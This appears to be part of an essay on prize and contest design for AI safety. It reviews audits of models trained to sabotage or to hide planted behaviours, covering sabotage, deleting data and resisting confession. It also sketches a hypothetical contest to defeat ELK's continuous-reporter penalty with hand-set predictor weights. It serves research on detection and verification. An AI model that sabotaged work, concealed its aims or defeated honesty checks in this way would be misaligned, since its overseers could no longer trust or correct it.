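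An audit at Anthropic went much better, but its targets were easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who used them classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two admitted their aim in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost in the summary because many of the thousands of transcripts contained less serious misbehaviour.

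Sheshadri and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They combined each method with two kinds of training against confessing, which made 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which generated varied passages of text for the model to continue. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a model that had none.

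### From planted behaviour to natural motives

Planting known behaviours in a model lets researchers measure the detection probability, q, which a sponsor normally has to guess. If an audit finds 80 of 100 planted behaviours, q is about 0.8 for behaviours like those. Finding nothing in another model is then much more informative, provided that any problem in it would be equally easy to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that this proviso matters a lot. With the same investigator and list of behaviours, the investigator's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Taking these rates as q and ignoring false alarms, an audit that found nothing would raise the probability that the model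 is sound from a prior of 0.5 to 0.67 in the easy case and 0.56 in the hard one. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best represents the models auditors will face.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the effect of training by planting three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then applied four tools designed to detect a quirk from a model's internal activity. The tools' success still depended heavily on the training method. They often worked less well when the quirk was mixed into the model's normal training, which is more realistic. The researchers conclude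 that success on current model organisms is a doubtful guide to success on real models.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to converse and made their written reasoning less natural. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained them by a gentler method. They also tested a tool that reads likely words from a model's middle layers, and its usefulness to an investigator looking for the rule improved most where general ability recovered most. An audit's success rate on planted behaviours may therefore overstate or understate its success rate on natural ones, and nobody yet knows which.

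Sometimes a model barely shows the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen AuditBench models using criteria set in advance, and seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what the model does because they wrote the behaviour into its training data. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that, even if the planting works perfectly, the model's beliefs and motives are as hard to establish as any other model's. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on models trained to imitate lies that other prompts had produced, and warns that real lying could emerge at any stage of training and leave different traces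 inside the model.

A prize built on planted models therefore tests auditors and their tools, which is still worth paying for. A sponsor could reward whoever best identifies the planted behaviours in a secret set of models, including benign ones, and separately reward whoever trains a model that defeats the winning method. *Did you lie?* suggests this kind of contest, with models trained against the detectors, to support stronger claims about reliability. Such a contest can't certify that a particular commercial model has no deceptive motive.

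### Do worst cases matter if they never happen?

Critics of ARC's method usually object that its counterexamples may never occur. ARC concedes this but keeps to its standard. When entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state, ARC said that in practice the best compressor would probably translate honestly in some places and imitate a person in others. That outcome is milder than ARC's counterexample, but a developer would still not know where the translation was honest.

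Cryptographers are more willing to tolerate exceptions. Many large numbers are easy to factor, such as twice a large prime. The factoring assumption covers randomly chosen numbers and allows for rare easy ones. That is enough for RSA because users choose their own primes and can avoid the easy cases. The developer of a neural network doesn't choose how it represents the world, and nobody knows how often training produces an awkward representation. Researchers therefore have no distribution to average over, and can reasonably insist that a method work in every case.

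ARC's counterexamples are a poor way to predict what will happen to a particular model. Naor warns that when assumption A implies assumption B, a challenge for A can't serve as a challenge for B, because someone may refute A while B remains true. Here, A is the claim that a strategy works in every possible world, and B is the claim that it works on the models people will actually train. ARC's counterexamples refute only A.

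Sometimes the disagreement depends on something researchers could observe. ARC describes a common optimistic view that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later step needs only a small adjustment. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops an entirely new way of predicting. Even while the new method has little influence, an honest reporter must learn a whole new translation rather than make a small adjustment. If networks change their methods only gradually, the optimists have a strong case. Experiments on small models could at least show how often abrupt changes occur.

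### Vague proposals and paid counterexamples

A sponsor who pays builders before anyone has fixed a target may reward vague ideas. ARC's rules limited this risk. An entrant who had a broad idea but no counterexample to it had to describe at least one version precisely enough to implement. ARC also advised anyone proposing a penalty that would favour honest reporters to have in mind a concrete case, with all the listed difficulties, where they could confirm that the penalty worked. ARC still paid for strategies that nobody had tried on a model.

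The objection is weaker when a field has no candidate solutions yet. If ARC had offered a breaker prize for ELK instead, the only targets would have been strategies ARC had already defeated, so builders had to propose something new first. Once a proposal is precise, the case for paying breakers rather than builders gets stronger.

A sponsor could pay for counterexamples to a published safety argument, as ARC's intermediate prizes partly did. The text would stay fixed and anyone could read it. Because entrants would attack the argument itself, nobody would need to show that a result from a smaller instance applies to it. The sponsor and an entrant could still disagree about whether a described situation is possible, and a sponsor who wrote the argument would have a reason to say it isn't. Requiring a working demonstration would remove most of that dispute, but someone would again have to show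 that the smaller instance bears on the argument.

### An illustration: attacking the continuous reporter

The following contest and its numbers are hypothetical. The contest uses a breaker prize to test one of the winning ELK ideas, that a reporter's answers should change smoothly.

ARC explains the idea with a robber who raises a screen showing a false picture of the vault. Raising it takes him one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. Almost nothing in the vault differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so an honest reporter gives almost the same answers for both. A reporter that imitates a person watching the footage reports that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth. Penalising abrupt changes should therefore favour the honest reporter.

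The sponsor writes a small simulated vault whose program records the diamond's true position, and publishes a program for training reporters. Let h be a predictor's internal state and r(h) the position that the reporter gives. Training minimises

error on untampered scenes + λ × average of |r(h₁) − r(h₂)|²,

where the average covers pairs of states that lie within a distance δ of each other, including states from tampered scenes. The sponsor fixes λ and δ and claims that, for any suitable predictor, the resulting reporter will locate the diamond correctly in at least 90 per cent of tampered scenes. Contestants submit predictors small enough to train on one graphics card. A script awards the prize if a submission passes three checks:

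- The predictor forecasts new footage as well as the sponsor's own.
- A linear probe trained on the true positions finds the diamond in at least 99 per cent of tampered scenes, which shows that the predictor's state contains the answer.
- The reporter falls below 90 per cent in each of three training runs with fresh random seeds.

The repeated runs guard against luck. If a sound combination failed once in a hundred runs, it would fail three times in a row about once in a million.

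Someone could probably win quickly by setting the predictor's weights by hand. They could store the picture on the screen at full scale and the diamond's true position at one-thousandth scale, then scale the position back up for later calculations. If the diamond's positions in two tampered scenes were ten metres apart, the stored positions would differ by only 0.01. An honest reporter would be penalized heavily for giving such different answers to such similar states, while a reporter that described the picture would receive almost no penalty. This entry would give judges a runnable example of ARC's objection that small internal changes can mean large changes in the world.

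The sponsor should therefore offer a small prize for hand-set weights and a larger one for ordinary training. For the larger prize, contestants would choose only from a published list of network designs and training settings, and the sponsor would repeat the training. Winning the small prize would show that the strategy fails for some predictor that can actually be built, but it would be little evidence about whether training produces such predictors. Winning the larger prize would show that the failure can arise without anyone designing it, which is a good reason not to rely on this penalty with these settings. A builder might reply with a better measure of distance, though ARC doubts that one exists. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

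If nobody won the larger prize, the strategy would look more promising for small predictors in this vault, by an amount that depends on q. The sponsor could add an easy prize with λ set to zero, so that someone winning it would show that capable people had tried.

Success in the simulated vault would not support the worst-case claim, because ARC has already described a world in which the strategy fails. The linear probe also excludes the predictors that worry ARC most, those from which the truth takes a long calculation to extract. Success in the simulation also would not carry over easily to real buildings. ARC raised this problem with entrants who proposed training reporters entirely in simulation. It thought that sufficiently realistic simulations were too hard to write, and that if an AI system learned to simulate the world instead, people would need an honest reporter to tell them what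 was happening inside the simulation.
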